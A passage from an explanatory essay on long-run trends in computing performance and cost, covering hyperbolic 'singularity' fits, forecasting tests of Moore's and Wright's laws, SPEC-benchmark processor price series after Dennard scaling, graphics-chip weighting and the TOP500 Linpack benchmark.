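$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\varepsilon(t),\varepsilon(t')\bigr) = \sigma^2 e^{-|t-t'|/\rho}$$

so the correlation falls to 37 percent after $\rho$ years. The group tried three other shapes for this decline and chose the exponential one because it fitted best. They estimated all the parameters separately for each series.

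The doubling time and the date of the singularity follow from the fitted parameters:

$$T(t) = \frac{\ln 2}{\beta}\bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr), \qquad t_s = -\frac{\alpha + 1/\lambda}{\beta}$$

Changing the units, say from kilobits to megabits, changes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but leaves $\lambda$ and $t_s$ as they were.

### Shrinking doubling times and very uncertain dates

$\lambda$ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so their estimated doubling times shrink. The fits also give each series a singularity date, but Nagy and colleagues consider the errors much too large for the dates to be meaningful.

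Errors in $\lambda$ have a large effect on the predicted date of the singularity, which depends on $1/\lambda$. If the doubling time today is $T$, the time left before the singularity is $T/(|\lambda| \ln 2)$. For a doubling time of one year, that is 14 years if $\lambda$ is $-0.1$, 29 years if it is $-0.05$ and 72 years if it is $-0.02$. A fit can therefore show convincingly that $\lambda$ is negative and still leave the date uncertain by half a century.

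Moravec's doubling times have the same problem. He gives four years for 1900 to 1940, two years for 1940 to 1980 and one year for the late 1990s. If we place the first two at the middle of their periods, the doubling time fell by one year every 20 years and would have reached zero in 2000. But a line from 1960 through the one-year figure, placed at 1998, reaches zero in 2036.

Three of the four researchers, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), argue in *The singularity as a phase transition* that such a date marks the latest point by which the trend must change, not a moment of infinite performance. Their example is a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper did not claim that the population would become infinite, and growth no longer follows the hyperbola, mostly because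 fertility fell.

On this reading, a well-fitting hyperbola is a reason to expect a slowdown, though it does not show when the slowdown will start. Kurzweil's supporters would then need a separate argument that the slowdown is still far off before they could use the 2011 result as evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

### A theory of why the curve might be hyperbolic

In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive the formula from assumptions about how inventions arrive. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that an innovation has arrived by year $t$. They assume that its unit cost $c$, the inverse of performance, depends only on $F$, falls as $F$ rises and is never negative. They also assume that the costs of independent technologies add up. Up to a constant factor, only one function meets these conditions:

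$$c = -\ln F(t)$$

Next, they suppose that an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives when the last of them is ready. The arrival date is then the largest of many random dates. For most common distributions, statistical theory gives the maximum of many such dates an approximate form:

$$F(t) = \exp\left\{-\bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr)^{-1/\lambda}\right\}$$

Inserting this in the cost formula and inverting the result gives the fitted curve, $y = (1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t))^{1/\lambda}$. Growth is exponential if $\lambda$ is zero and slower than exponential if it is positive. If $\lambda$ is negative, every required advance must arrive by a certain date, the singularity, when the cost reaches zero.

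The derivation shows that a hyperbola can come from something other than Kurzweil's feedback loop. But nothing in the history of computing suggests a deadline by which every advance is certain, and an invention still costs money once its arrival is certain. Adding even a small minimum cost to the formula makes performance level off near the deadline instead of becoming infinite.

### Which accelerating curve fits best

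The group then compared the hyperbola with the exponential, double exponential and broken line. A curve with more parameters nearly always fits better, so they scored each one with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts credit for complexity. For $k$ parameters and $n$ data points, it is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2\ln(\text{likelihood})$$

and lower scores are better. The likelihood is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed data. The exponential has four parameters, two for the trend and two for the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the broken line has six. With 20 data points, each extra parameter adds three points to the score, so the broken line must raise the logarithm of the likelihood by at least 1.5 to beat the hyperbola.

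It did so in five of the six series, all except communication speed in kilobits per second. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. But Nagy and colleagues write that the differences are much too small to rank the three accelerating forms, and that the double exponential might still give the best predictions. They expect the broken line to predict poorly despite its good scores, because the trend could break again.

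The data clearly reject only the exponential model. The confidence intervals for $\lambda$ rule it out in favour of the hyperbola. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejects it in favour of the broken line in all six series.

The accelerating curves are hard to tell apart on past data because each can match the series' level, growth rate and average curvature. They differ in how the curvature changes, which the data hardly constrain. If the doubling time in the last year of data is one year and is shrinking by 2 percent a year, the number of doublings $s$ years later is $50(e^{0.02s}-1)$ on a double exponential and $-50\ln(1-0.02s)$ on a hyperbola. The table also includes an exponential with a constant doubling time of one year.

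| Years from the last data point | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years before | −50 doublings | −31.6 | −34.7 |
| 20 years before | −20 | −16.5 | −16.8 |
| 20 years after | 20 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| 40 years after | 40 | 61.3 | 80.5 |
| 50 years after | 50 | 85.9 | infinite |

The two accelerating curves are a third of a doubling apart 20 years before the last data point. Forty years after it, they differ by 19 doublings, or a factor of about 600,000. A broken line whose last segment doubles every year gives the same forecast as the exponential.

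If the data end in 2005, the row for 20 years after corresponds to 2025. By then the accelerating curves would be 24 and 47 times above the exponential but would differ from each other by only a factor of two. We could therefore learn fairly soon from new data whether a trend this curved had continued, but it would take much longer to distinguish a double exponential from a hyperbola.

### Weak points in the test

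The six series provide fewer than six independent tests, because each function is measured twice, in physical units and per dollar, using many of the same devices. All three functions also moved from mechanical or simple electrical devices to electronic and optical ones during the twentieth century. A single switch from slow to fast growth in each function would be enough to reject the exponential in every series, and the BIC scores give some support to this explanation.

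The few nineteenth-century points strongly influence the fits, and Moravec and Nordhaus disagree most about early computing performance. Both men's figures for the gain up to 1940 are far below the later growth, so neither would make the century's trend a straight line. But Nordhaus's smaller gain favours a sudden break and Moravec's favours a smooth curve, so the early points matter most for choosing between the two, which the BIC left unresolved. Old devices cannot fully explain the bend, because the one series that starts after 1900 also bends.

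Keeping only record-setting machines can add a little false growth. The data include few old machines per decade and many recent ones, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. If recorded performance scatters by about one doubling, the best of 100 machines will look 2.5 doublings better than a typical one. If coverage was thin before the war and dense after it, this alone will bend the series slightly upward. The effect is small next to the 48 doublings in Kurzweil's curve for the twentieth century.

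The p-values for the broken line are only approximate if the group used the standard version of the likelihood-ratio test. If the true trend has no break, the break year has no meaning, and the usual rule for counting extra parameters no longer strictly applies. Simulating many series without a break and fitting broken lines to them would give more reliable p-values.

The most important limitation is that the series stop at about the time Dennard scaling failed, so the fits cover almost none of the period in which chipmakers had to find other ways to raise performance. Nagy and colleagues call fits to past data an unreliable guide to the future.

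### What happened to the series after 2005

Nobody appears to have published a refit of all six series with later data. The 2014 check by MIRI came closest, extending Koh and Magee's figures for MIPS per dollar and finding a continuing exponential trend. But MIRI did not estimate $\lambda$ or compare the four curves, and AI Impacts found that the links to MIRI's data appeared to be broken. Of the three accelerating forms, the broken line would best fit a steady exponential after 2005, though Nagy's group had expected that form to predict poorly.

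Decad, Fontana and Hetzler (2013), who worked at IBM, reported in a talk that gains in storage density were shrinking, most clearly in hard disks and flash memory, and that costs per gigabyte would not keep falling at their historical pace. They also cited manufacturers' reluctance to invest in new capacity. Hard disk prices rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, and MIRI found them comparatively flat from then until its 2014 post. The effect of a flood on prices is little evidence about the limits of the technology, but the slowdown in density is directly relevant because one of the six series measures density.

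*Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) plots how much processing power, disk space and long-distance bandwidth \$1 million bought for several particle-physics experiments over three decades. Processing power doubled about every 1.3 years throughout, and disk capacity grew almost as fast, though the figures are also compatible with a marked slowdown from about 2010. The bandwidth series jumps when European governments ended their telephone monopolies, so a steep fall in communication prices does not always reflect new cable technology.

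Thirty years of growth at a constant rate is weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. Between 1983 and 2013, Kurzweil's formula departs from the straight line between its endpoints by at most a factor of about two, which would be hard to see in data from real purchases. A slowdown after 2010 is stronger evidence, because none of the accelerating curves is consistent with one.

A proper refit would need several things that MIRI's extension did not have. It would need record machines, storage devices and cables from 2005 to 2026, chosen under Koh and Magee's rules. MIPS is no longer a sensible unit for the fastest chips, so the refit would also need a measure that covers both old and new machines, and a test of whether a different measure changes the result. A second fit should start in 1945, to check whether the curvature remains without the mechanical era. The comparison should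 also include a curve that can bend downward after 2005 and a line with two breaks, since Nordhaus found speed-ups in both 1945 and 1985.

### Constant rates within single technologies

Magee's later work returned to constant rates. He and several collaborators collected performance data on 28 technologies, and *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that the curves continued to look exponential, but at very different rates. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), electronic computation improved 33 percent a year, magnetic storage 32 percent, optical storage 27 percent and optical communication 65 percent. At its rate, the performance of electronic computation doubles in a little over two years.

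These rates need not contradict the 2011 result. The 28 technologies are narrower than Koh and Magee's three functions, and a series can accelerate when it moves from slowly improving technologies to faster ones, as with the upper envelope described earlier. This explanation works for communication if older cables improved more slowly than optical ones. It works less well for storage, because optical storage improved more slowly than magnetic storage, so a move to optical discs alone could not have produced lasting acceleration.

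*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) goes further, describing the evidence for constant yearly rates as consistent. It uses record-setting data for a whole technology, much as Nagy's group did, and argues that apparent slowdowns within a technology tend not to last. But its list of supporting studies includes Nordhaus's 2007 paper, in which growth sped up sharply after the war and again in 1985. A constant rate describes many technologies well over a few decades, and the long computing series are the main exception.

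### Forecasting tests on 62 technologies

In 2011, the group announced that it was working on out-of-sample tests. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reported the results of testing forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years and had no gaps. For every possible starting year, the researchers fitted each rule to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and measured the error on a logarithmic scale.

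The test began with six rules. One was a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, under which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced. The others were a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule based on annual production, and two combinations. None of the six was a hyperbola, a double exponential or a broken line in time, so the test did not settle the question the 2011 paper had left open.

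Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the constant-rate rule close behind. The two are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. If production grows at rate $g$ and cost falls as production to the power $-w$, cost falls at the constant rate $wg$. Only technologies whose production growth rate changed could distinguish the rules, and Nagy and colleagues had too few examples. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In the great majority of cases, the two rules' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

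The test also gave a reason to distrust curves with extra parameters. Nordhaus's rule, which combines time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers removed it from the comparison. Another combination did worse at long horizons, and they attributed this to its extra parameter. The hyperbola has one more parameter than the exponential and the broken line has two, so their better fits in 2011 do not show that they would have forecast better.

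The square root of the logarithmic forecast error rose by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast. The forecast for household solar electricity, based on data up to 2009, had an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about a factor of five for 2030.

Nagy and colleagues saw a strong tendency towards constant rates but did not withdraw the 2011 result. They concluded that a constant rate is a reasonable approximation only over short periods, and that Wright's law may do significantly better over long ones. Under Wright's law, the fall in cost accelerates if production growth accelerates, as it might when people find new uses for cheaper computers. This resembles Kurzweil's assumption about resources, but economists can check it against production figures.

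### Random shocks and how long a series must be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the errors differently. In a regression, a technology that is unusually cheap one year is expected to return to its trend line. They instead modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Shocks never fade, so a good year lowers all later costs. For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead that uses the last $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated $K^2$, is

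$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ comes from uncertainty about the average rate. The factor in front is there because $K$ must be estimated too.

"How predictable is technological progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were falling by a statistically significant amount. It based each forecast on only the previous five changes in cost, which allowed 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. After allowing for shocks that were correlated from year to year, it found that the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution. Some technologies had breaks in their trends, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

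A series that follows a random walk can look curved by chance, which matters for the 2011 result. The model of Nagy's group partly allows for this, since its errors behave almost like a random walk if the decay time $\rho$ is very long. Farmer and Lafond still consider a random walk better than a fixed trend line for both forecasting and statistical tests.

Their figures can also show how long a series must be before acceleration is distinguishable from forecast error. Transistor prices in their data fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year over 38 years, halving about every 17 months, and $K$ was 0.24. The table compares the typical error of a constant-rate forecast, from the formula above, to the lead a trend would gain over that forecast if its growth rate rose by 1.2 percent a year, as in Kurzweil's formula.

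| Forecast horizon | Typical error of a constant-rate forecast | Lead of the accelerating trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | factor of 2.4 | factor of 1.4 |
| 20 years | factor of 3.9 | factor of 3.8 |
| 40 years | factor of 9.5 | factor of 330 |

After 20 years, an acceleration as gradual as Kurzweil's produces a deviation from a constant-rate trend no larger than an ordinary forecast error. The 2013 study used records of 39 years or less, and the later one tested forecasts up to 20 years ahead, so both could easily find constant rates even if the long-run trend were accelerating. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge this possibility, citing Nordhaus and the 2011 paper as evidence that Moore's law may hold only over spans of 50 years or less.

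A century of data is enough to detect the acceleration in Kurzweil's formula, whose average logarithmic growth rate is 0.19 higher in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first. If yearly shocks were as large as those for transistors, the average growth rate over 50 years would have a standard error of 0.034, and the 0.19 increase would be four times the standard error of the difference between the two halves. If shocks were as large as those for memory chips, where $K$ was 0.38, the increase would still be 2.5 times the standard error.

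The evidence is much weaker if the series starts in 1945. If shocks are as large as those for transistors, the fall in Nordhaus's post-war doubling times from 1.7 to 1.3 years is only about twice its standard error, and part of it may come from his switch to benchmarks.

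## Processors after Dennard scaling ended

Nordhaus's data end in 2006, after two decades in which computing per dollar grew by more than 80 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used his approach to follow central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most programs, up to 2022. On one of their measures, performance per dollar grew 80 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 29 percent a year until 2015, and 12 percent a year after that. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 1.2 years to 2.8 and then to 5.9.

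From 2005 to 2022, performance per dollar on this measure rose 28-fold, while Kurzweil's formula gives a rise of about 100,000-fold. Processor improvement clearly slowed, but the estimated size and date of the slowdown depend on the benchmark, the prices, the years in which the fitted line is allowed to bend, and whether graphics chips are included in the same series.

### What a SPEC score measures

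The performance data come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose members include hardware makers, software companies and universities. Its benchmarks, like the 2000 version that Nordhaus used, measure how long a computer takes to run real programs. The integer programs work mostly with whole numbers and include a compiler, a video compressor and a route planner. The floating-point programs include programs for weather forecasting and fluid dynamics.

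Each set of programs has two kinds of score. For a speed score, the computer runs one copy of each program, and SPEC divides a fixed reference machine's time by the computer's time. The reference machine for the 2017 suite, an old Sun server, took 1,775 seconds to run one program, so a computer that takes 354 seconds scores 5. For a rate score, the computer runs several copies at once, and SPEC multiplies the ratio of times by the number of copies. The reference machine took 1,592 seconds to run one copy of a similar program, so a computer that finishes eight copies in 542 seconds scores $8 \times 1592/542 = 23.5$. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for all the programs in the set.

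A processor with twice as many cores can run up to twice as many copies of a benchmark at once, which can nearly double its rate score and leave its speed score unchanged. This difference became important once manufacturers turned from faster clocks to more cores. The rate score suits a server that handles many separate requests, while the speed score is more relevant to someone waiting for one task to finish.

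Speed scores do reward extra cores a little. SPEC's rules for the 2017 suite let the compiler split a speed run, but not a rate run, into threads that run in parallel. Testers can also choose how many threads a speed run uses. According to the hardware site Techgage, all the floating-point speed tests in that suite can use several threads, but only one of the integer speed tests can. Integer speed is therefore the closest of the four measures to single-core speed.

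### Joining the suites and adding prices

Coyle and Hampton used the suites of 2000, 2006 and 2017, whose scores are on different scales because the programs and the reference machine change between suites. To convert the scores, they used computers tested under two suites, a method Robert Munafo describes on his web page *The SPEC Benchmarks*. One Cisco server, for example, scored 83 for integer speed on the 2006 suite and 9.86 on the 2017 suite, so they multiplied every 2017 score for integer speed by 83/9.86, or about 8.4. Further conversions of this kind put all the scores on the scale of the 1992 suite.

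Such a link is exact only if the ratio between the two suites' scores is the same for every computer, and it isn't. SPEC says no formula can convert scores from one suite to another, and Munafo suggests allowing for an error of a factor of two in either direction.

The link for floating-point speed looks especially weak. Its conversion factor from 2017 to 2006 is only 1.3, while the factors for the other three measures lie between 7 and 10. The factor is probably low because the Cisco server could use all its cores on the 2017 floating-point tests, which gave it a very high score. A processor with fewer cores would gain much less from this, so converting its score with the Cisco factor would understate its speed.

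Coyle and Hampton collected release prices from three hardware websites, partly from archived pages, and averaged them where the sites disagreed. For a computer with several processors, they multiplied the price of one by the number of processors, which probably overstates the cost. They converted the prices to 2021 dollars and applied Nordhaus's yearly charge for interest and depreciation. This charge is a constant fraction of the price, so it does not affect the growth rates. They priced only the processor, whereas Nordhaus priced the whole computer, so their series is not a direct continuation of his.

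The data include prices for only about 4 percent of the processors with scores. For integer rate, 299 of the 7,921 performance observations have prices. The performance trends are therefore much better measured than the cost trends.

### Slower growth on all four benchmarks

Like Nordhaus, Coyle and Hampton fitted a line of connected segments, with $c(t)$ as the cost of computation in year $t$:

$$\log_{10} c(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 \max(0,\,t-2005) + \beta_3 \max(0,\,t-2015)$$

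The slope is $\beta_1$ until 2005, $\beta_1+\beta_2$ from 2005 to 2015 and $\beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3$ afterwards. The first knot, or possible bend, is at 2005 because Dennard scaling ended around 2004. The second is at 2015 to space the knots about equally. For integer rate, the coefficients are $-0.254$, $+0.145$ and $+0.058$, so the cost falls by 0.254 a year until 2005, 0.109 a year until 2015 and 0.051 a year afterwards.

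The paper multiplies these figures by 100 and labels them percentages, but they are base-10 logarithms. A rate of 25.4 "percent" means the cost falls by $1 - 10^{-0.254}$, or 44 percent, each year. The table gives each rate and, in brackets, the time in which the cost halves and performance per dollar doubles.

| Benchmark | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer rate | 0.254 (1.2 years) | 0.109 (2.8 years) | 0.051 (5.9 years) |
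| Floating-point rate | 0.260 (1.2 years) | 0.104 (2.9 years) | 0.042 (7.2 years) |
| Integer speed | 0.110 (2.7 years) | 0.062 (4.8 years) | 0.024 (12.5 years) |
| Floating-point speed | 0.155 (1.9 years) | 0.083 (3.6 years) | −0.061 (cost doubles in 5.0 years) |
| Average | 0.195 (1.5 years) | 0.090 (3.4 years) | 0.014 (21 years) |

Progress slowed on every benchmark in both periods, although the changes for integer speed are not statistically significant. After 2015, the cost of floating-point speed rose by 15 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and scientific computing pushed up the prices of suitable processors, and that the pandemic and other supply disruptions pushed them up further after 2020. They note that the slowdown began before the pandemic.

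Another possible explanation is that the type of processor tested changed. Floating-point speed scores were still rising 14 percent a year after 2015, so for the cost to rise 15 percent a year, the price of the tested processors had to rise about 32 percent a year, or nearly sevenfold over seven years. This figure is rough because the samples with and without prices differ, but an increase that large looks more like a move to bigger processors than a rise in the price of similar ones. Buyers of a processor with dozens of cores pay for all of them, even if a task can use only a few. The weak link between the suites may also have understated the newer processors' speed.

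This one benchmark accounts for much of the slowdown in the average. Without it, the average rate after 2015 is 0.039 instead of 0.014, and the halving time is under 8 years instead of 21.

### How the measure moves the break

Coyle and Hampton also fitted the same kind of line to the scores alone, without prices. The table converts their results to doubling times.

| Benchmark | Until 2005 | 2005–2015 | After 2015 |
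|---|---|---|---|
| Integer speed | 2.4 years | 4.3 years | 7.9 years |
| Floating-point speed | 2.2 years | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| Integer rate | 2.5 years | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| Floating-point rate | 3.5 years | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |

Growth in speed scores slowed after 2005, as we would expect if faster clocks had been driving it. Rate scores grew somewhat faster after 2005 than before, because manufacturers kept adding cores, and their growth slowed only after 2015. Someone who looked only at rate scores up to 2015 could conclude that the end of Dennard scaling had not mattered.

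Dividing the rate scores by price moves their break back to 2005. The cost of integer rate fell much more slowly after 2005 even though the scores rose faster, so prices must account for the difference. The two sets of regressions imply that the price of a tested computer's processors fell by about 26 percent a year before 2005 and rose by about 10 percent a year in the following decade. These figures are also rough, but they suggest that the extra throughput after 2005 came partly from more expensive processors.

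Coyle and Hampton say in their abstract that the decline in the cost of computation slowed in the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their main results do not support this, because the average halving time more than doubles at the 2005 knot. Their evidence for the claim is in an appendix, where they move the knots.

### Other years for the bends

In the appendix, the knots are in 2006, 2013 and 2017, which divide the processors into groups of similar size. The average cost halves every 2.0 years until 2006 and every 2.4 years from then until 2013, so the decline barely slowed when Dennard scaling ended. The cost is roughly flat from 2013 to 2017, then partially recovers its earlier trend, halving every 4.7 years.

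The two versions differ because a single segment from 2005 to 2015 averages several fast years with the start of the stall. For integer rate, the line with three knots explains 86.0 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost, against 83.9 percent with two knots. If we treat the processors as independent, the third knot improves the Bayesian information criterion, which Nagy and colleagues used, by over 30 points after the penalty for the extra parameter. The three-knot line also fits better on both floating-point benchmarks, but not on integer speed.

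Processors of the same generation share a design and a manufacturing process, so their errors are probably correlated and the real advantage is smaller. The suite also changed close to the knots. The 2006 suite came a year after the first knot in the main version, and the 2017 suite in the year of the last knot in the appendix. If the conversion at the 2017 link were off by a factor of two, the error would be 0.043 a year when spread over seven years, almost as much as the 0.051 by which the cost of integer rate fell after 2015.

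Separate evidence from manufacturing supports a slowdown in the mid-2010s. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found that Intel moved to a new generation of smaller transistors every 1.9 years on average between 1994 and 2014. Kenneth Flamm found that the two-year cycle ended for good in 2014. By the time of his 2020 draft, *Measuring Moore's Law*, Intel was taking nearly five years to reach the next generation.

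The pandemic cannot explain a stall that began in 2013, though it may have held back the recovery after 2020. The choice of computers is a more general limitation. Companies mostly use SPEC scores to compare powerful servers, and Coyle and Hampton warn that their sample may not represent the personal computers and phones that people buy.

### Desktop processors and the dispute over Intel's prices

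Performance growth in desktop processors seems to have slowed before 2005. Byrne and colleagues, using SPEC scores, report that the performance of new Intel desktop processors rose 60 percent a year in the 1990s, 41 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. The last figure is based on rate scores, which include the contribution of extra cores.

The Shape of Code blog post *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) extends the integer scores of desktop-type computers to 2025. The blogger linked each pair of successive benchmark suites with a regression over computers tested on both, which is safer than relying on one machine. Performance grew about 26 percent a year on the 1992 and 1995 suites, 14 percent on each of the next two and 10.5 percent on the 2017 suite. The first tenfold improvement after 1992 took about ten years and the second about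 twenty. The blogger links a bend around 2007 to the end of Dennard scaling, but the fitted growth rate had already dropped with the 2000 suite and barely changed with the next one.

Some slowdown around 2000 makes sense, since the 1990s included one-time gains in clock speed. But the two sources give very different growth rates for the 1990s, 60 percent a year in one and 26 percent in the other. Byrne and colleagues averaged the new Intel processors of each year, while the blogger fitted trends through a wider range of computers.

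Economists also disagree about whether the fall in the price of processing power slowed at all before 2013. In the official US index, processor prices fell only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. After adjusting for performance, Byrne and colleagues found that they fell 42 percent a year, halving every 15 months. The official index follows the price of each model over time. That worked while Intel cut the price of older models as better ones came out. It cut the price of every desktop processor released in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about a fifth of those released after 2009. If list prices stay the same while each new model offers more for the money, an index that follows individual models misses most of the improvement.

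In their figures, list prices of new desktop processors fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance rose 29 percent a year from 2004. Together these rates imply a doubling time of about 1.9 years for performance per dollar. This is shorter than the 2.8 years that Coyle and Hampton found for integer rate from 2005 to 2015, but close to the 2.0 years in their appendix for 2006 to 2013.

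Flamm thinks the slowdown in price declines was real. He built his own index for Intel's desktop processors from detailed chip characteristics and found that price declines had slowed markedly over the previous decade. He attributes a published finding of no slowdown to variables omitted from the statistical model. He argues that benchmark scores cannot stand in for all of a chip's characteristics, because some characteristics affect manufacturing cost as well as speed. Byrne and colleagues reply in effect that such characteristics can mislead too, since a model that relies on clock speed will miss most of the progress made after clock speeds stalled. When they used technical characteristics instead of performance, their index also showed price declines slowing sharply after 2004.

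The dispute has limited bearing on whether progress accelerated. Even the most favourable estimate, a halving time of 15 months, is about the pace Nordhaus found for his last decade, so it shows progress continuing at a steady rate until 2013. That estimate stops before the mid-2010s slowdown seen in the other data.

### How much weight graphics chips get

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that a slowdown in processors matters little if a successor took over. From the late 2000s, programs that do many calculations in parallel increasingly moved to graphics chips. Coyle and Hampton added these chips, using Epoch AI's data on 470 chip models from 2006 onward. The cost of performance, measured in 32-bit operations per second, halved every 2.1 years until 2015 and every 3.7 years after that (falls of 0.142 and 0.081 orders of magnitude a year).

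A combined index needs a weight for each type of chip, and nobody had data on how much computing people did on graphics chips. Coyle and Hampton therefore tried three assumptions. In the low-growth case, the share of graphics chips starts at 1 percent in 2006 and grows 10 percent a year, reaching about 5 percent. In the high-growth case, it grows 30 percent a year and reaches 50 percent. In the third case, it follows their share in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and reaches 45 percent.

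| Index | Yearly fall, 2005–2015 | Yearly fall, 2015–2022 | Halving time, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors alone | 0.090 | 0.014 | 21 years |
| Low-growth share | 0.091 | 0.019 | 16 years |
| Top500 share | 0.101 | 0.059 | 5.1 years |
| High-growth share | 0.090 | 0.083 | 3.6 years |
| Graphics chips alone | 0.142 | 0.081 | 3.7 years |

Progress nearly stopped after 2015 if graphics chips have a small share, but hardly slowed if they have a large one. The share matters so much because the costs of graphics chips fell almost six times as fast as those of processors, on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out the doubtful benchmark for floating-point speed would reduce that ratio to about two.

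The high-growth index falls slightly faster than either of its parts, because the share itself keeps changing. If we average the logarithms of the two costs, with a share $w$ for graphics chips, the yearly fall of the combined index is

$$(1-w)\,r_P + w\,r_G + \frac{dw}{dt}\,D$$

where $r_P$ and $r_G$ are the yearly falls for processors and graphics chips, and $D$ is how far the cost of graphics chips has fallen below that of processors since 2006, on the logarithmic scale. The last term is the gain from users moving to the chips that had become cheaper. With both costs set equal in 2006, this formula comes close to all three published results. In the high-growth case, the last term supplies about 60 percent of the yearly fall after 2015. With the appendix's knots, processors and graphics chips both improve by about 0.06 a year after 2017, while the high-growth index improves by 0.127.

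Users who switch to cheaper chips save money, so the last term is legitimate. But it can't continue forever, because the share of graphics chips cannot exceed 100 percent. The term's size also depends on treating the two types of chip as equally good value in 2006. The index leaves out any gain from the switch itself, which may have been large for programs that suited graphics chips and was zero for programs that cannot run on them.

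The right share also depends on whose computing we measure. It is close to zero for a company that runs databases and close to one for a laboratory that trains neural networks. Counting every operation equally would favour graphics chips, because they perform so many. Coyle and Hampton describe the same problem in telecommunications, where the UK price of sending data fell by about 90 percent in the decade from 2010 if every byte counts equally. They note that bytes differ greatly in value to the people who pay for them.

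Progress does not accelerate again under any of the weightings. For graphics chips alone, performance per dollar took longer to double after 2015 than before, and even the high-growth index never returns to the 1.5-year halving time of 2000 to 2005. Graphics chips can still support Kurzweil's view if performance measures should include shorter number formats, or if the one-time gain from switching to these chips was very large.

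In *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (2023), Hampton estimates that the cost of computing has fallen about 100-fold since 2000 with a small share of graphics chips and nearly 300-fold with a large one, while the official price index for chips fell only threefold. After adjusting for performance, renting cloud computing by the hour cost less than a tenth of what it had a decade earlier, so its price halved at least every three years on average. That decline also slowed after the mid-2010s, and it was steepest when a new competitor entered the UK market, so rental prices reflect competition as well as better hardware. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computing is not holding back productivity, and they think progress may speed up again as cloud computing and AI spread.

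### Extending the series past 2022

Coyle and Hampton's study later appeared in *Telecommunications Policy*, and they deposited their cost series with the University of Cambridge as *Research data supporting "21st century progress in computing"*. They do not seem to have extended it past 2022. The integer scores in the blog post run to 2025 and show no recovery, but they don't include prices and are of little use for judging servers with many cores.

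Any extension now has to deal with another change of suite. In May 2026, SPEC (2026) released a successor to the 2017 suite, with 52 benchmarks instead of 43, a new reference machine and, again, no formula for converting older scores. From three months after the announcement, SPEC required anyone submitting a result from the 2017 suite to add one from the new suite, and after six months it stopped accepting results from the old suite. The three months in between should have produced computers with scores on both suites, which would allow a better link than one Cisco server.

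The speed tests in the new suite also use more threads and processes than those in the 2017 suite. If future processors gain cores faster than each core gains speed, speed scores will grow faster on the new suite than they would have on the old one. A series that chains the two suites could then bend upward in 2026 even if hardware kept improving at the same rate.

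## Supercomputer speed and energy efficiency

Coyle and Hampton's cost estimates are based on few prices, but two other long series don't use prices. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since June 1993. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and several co-authors have estimated how many computations computers perform per kilowatt-hour, starting with ENIAC in 1946. Supercomputer speed and computations per kilowatt-hour both grew at a nearly constant percentage rate for decades and then slowed.

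### The Linpack benchmark

TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a dense system of $n$ linear equations, in which nearly every equation involves every unknown. This takes about $2n^3/3$ additions and multiplications on 64-bit numbers. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains that the editors calculate the number of operations from the problem size instead of counting them, so a machine gets no credit for using an algorithm that needs fewer steps.

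The owner of a machine can choose $n$, the number of equations. The machine has to store about $n^2$ numbers, but the work grows with $n^3$, so in a bigger problem the processors do more arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. Machines therefore score best on problems that fill their memory. With 10 million equations, the data take up 800 terabytes, and the fastest machine of 2026 could finish the calculation in about five minutes.

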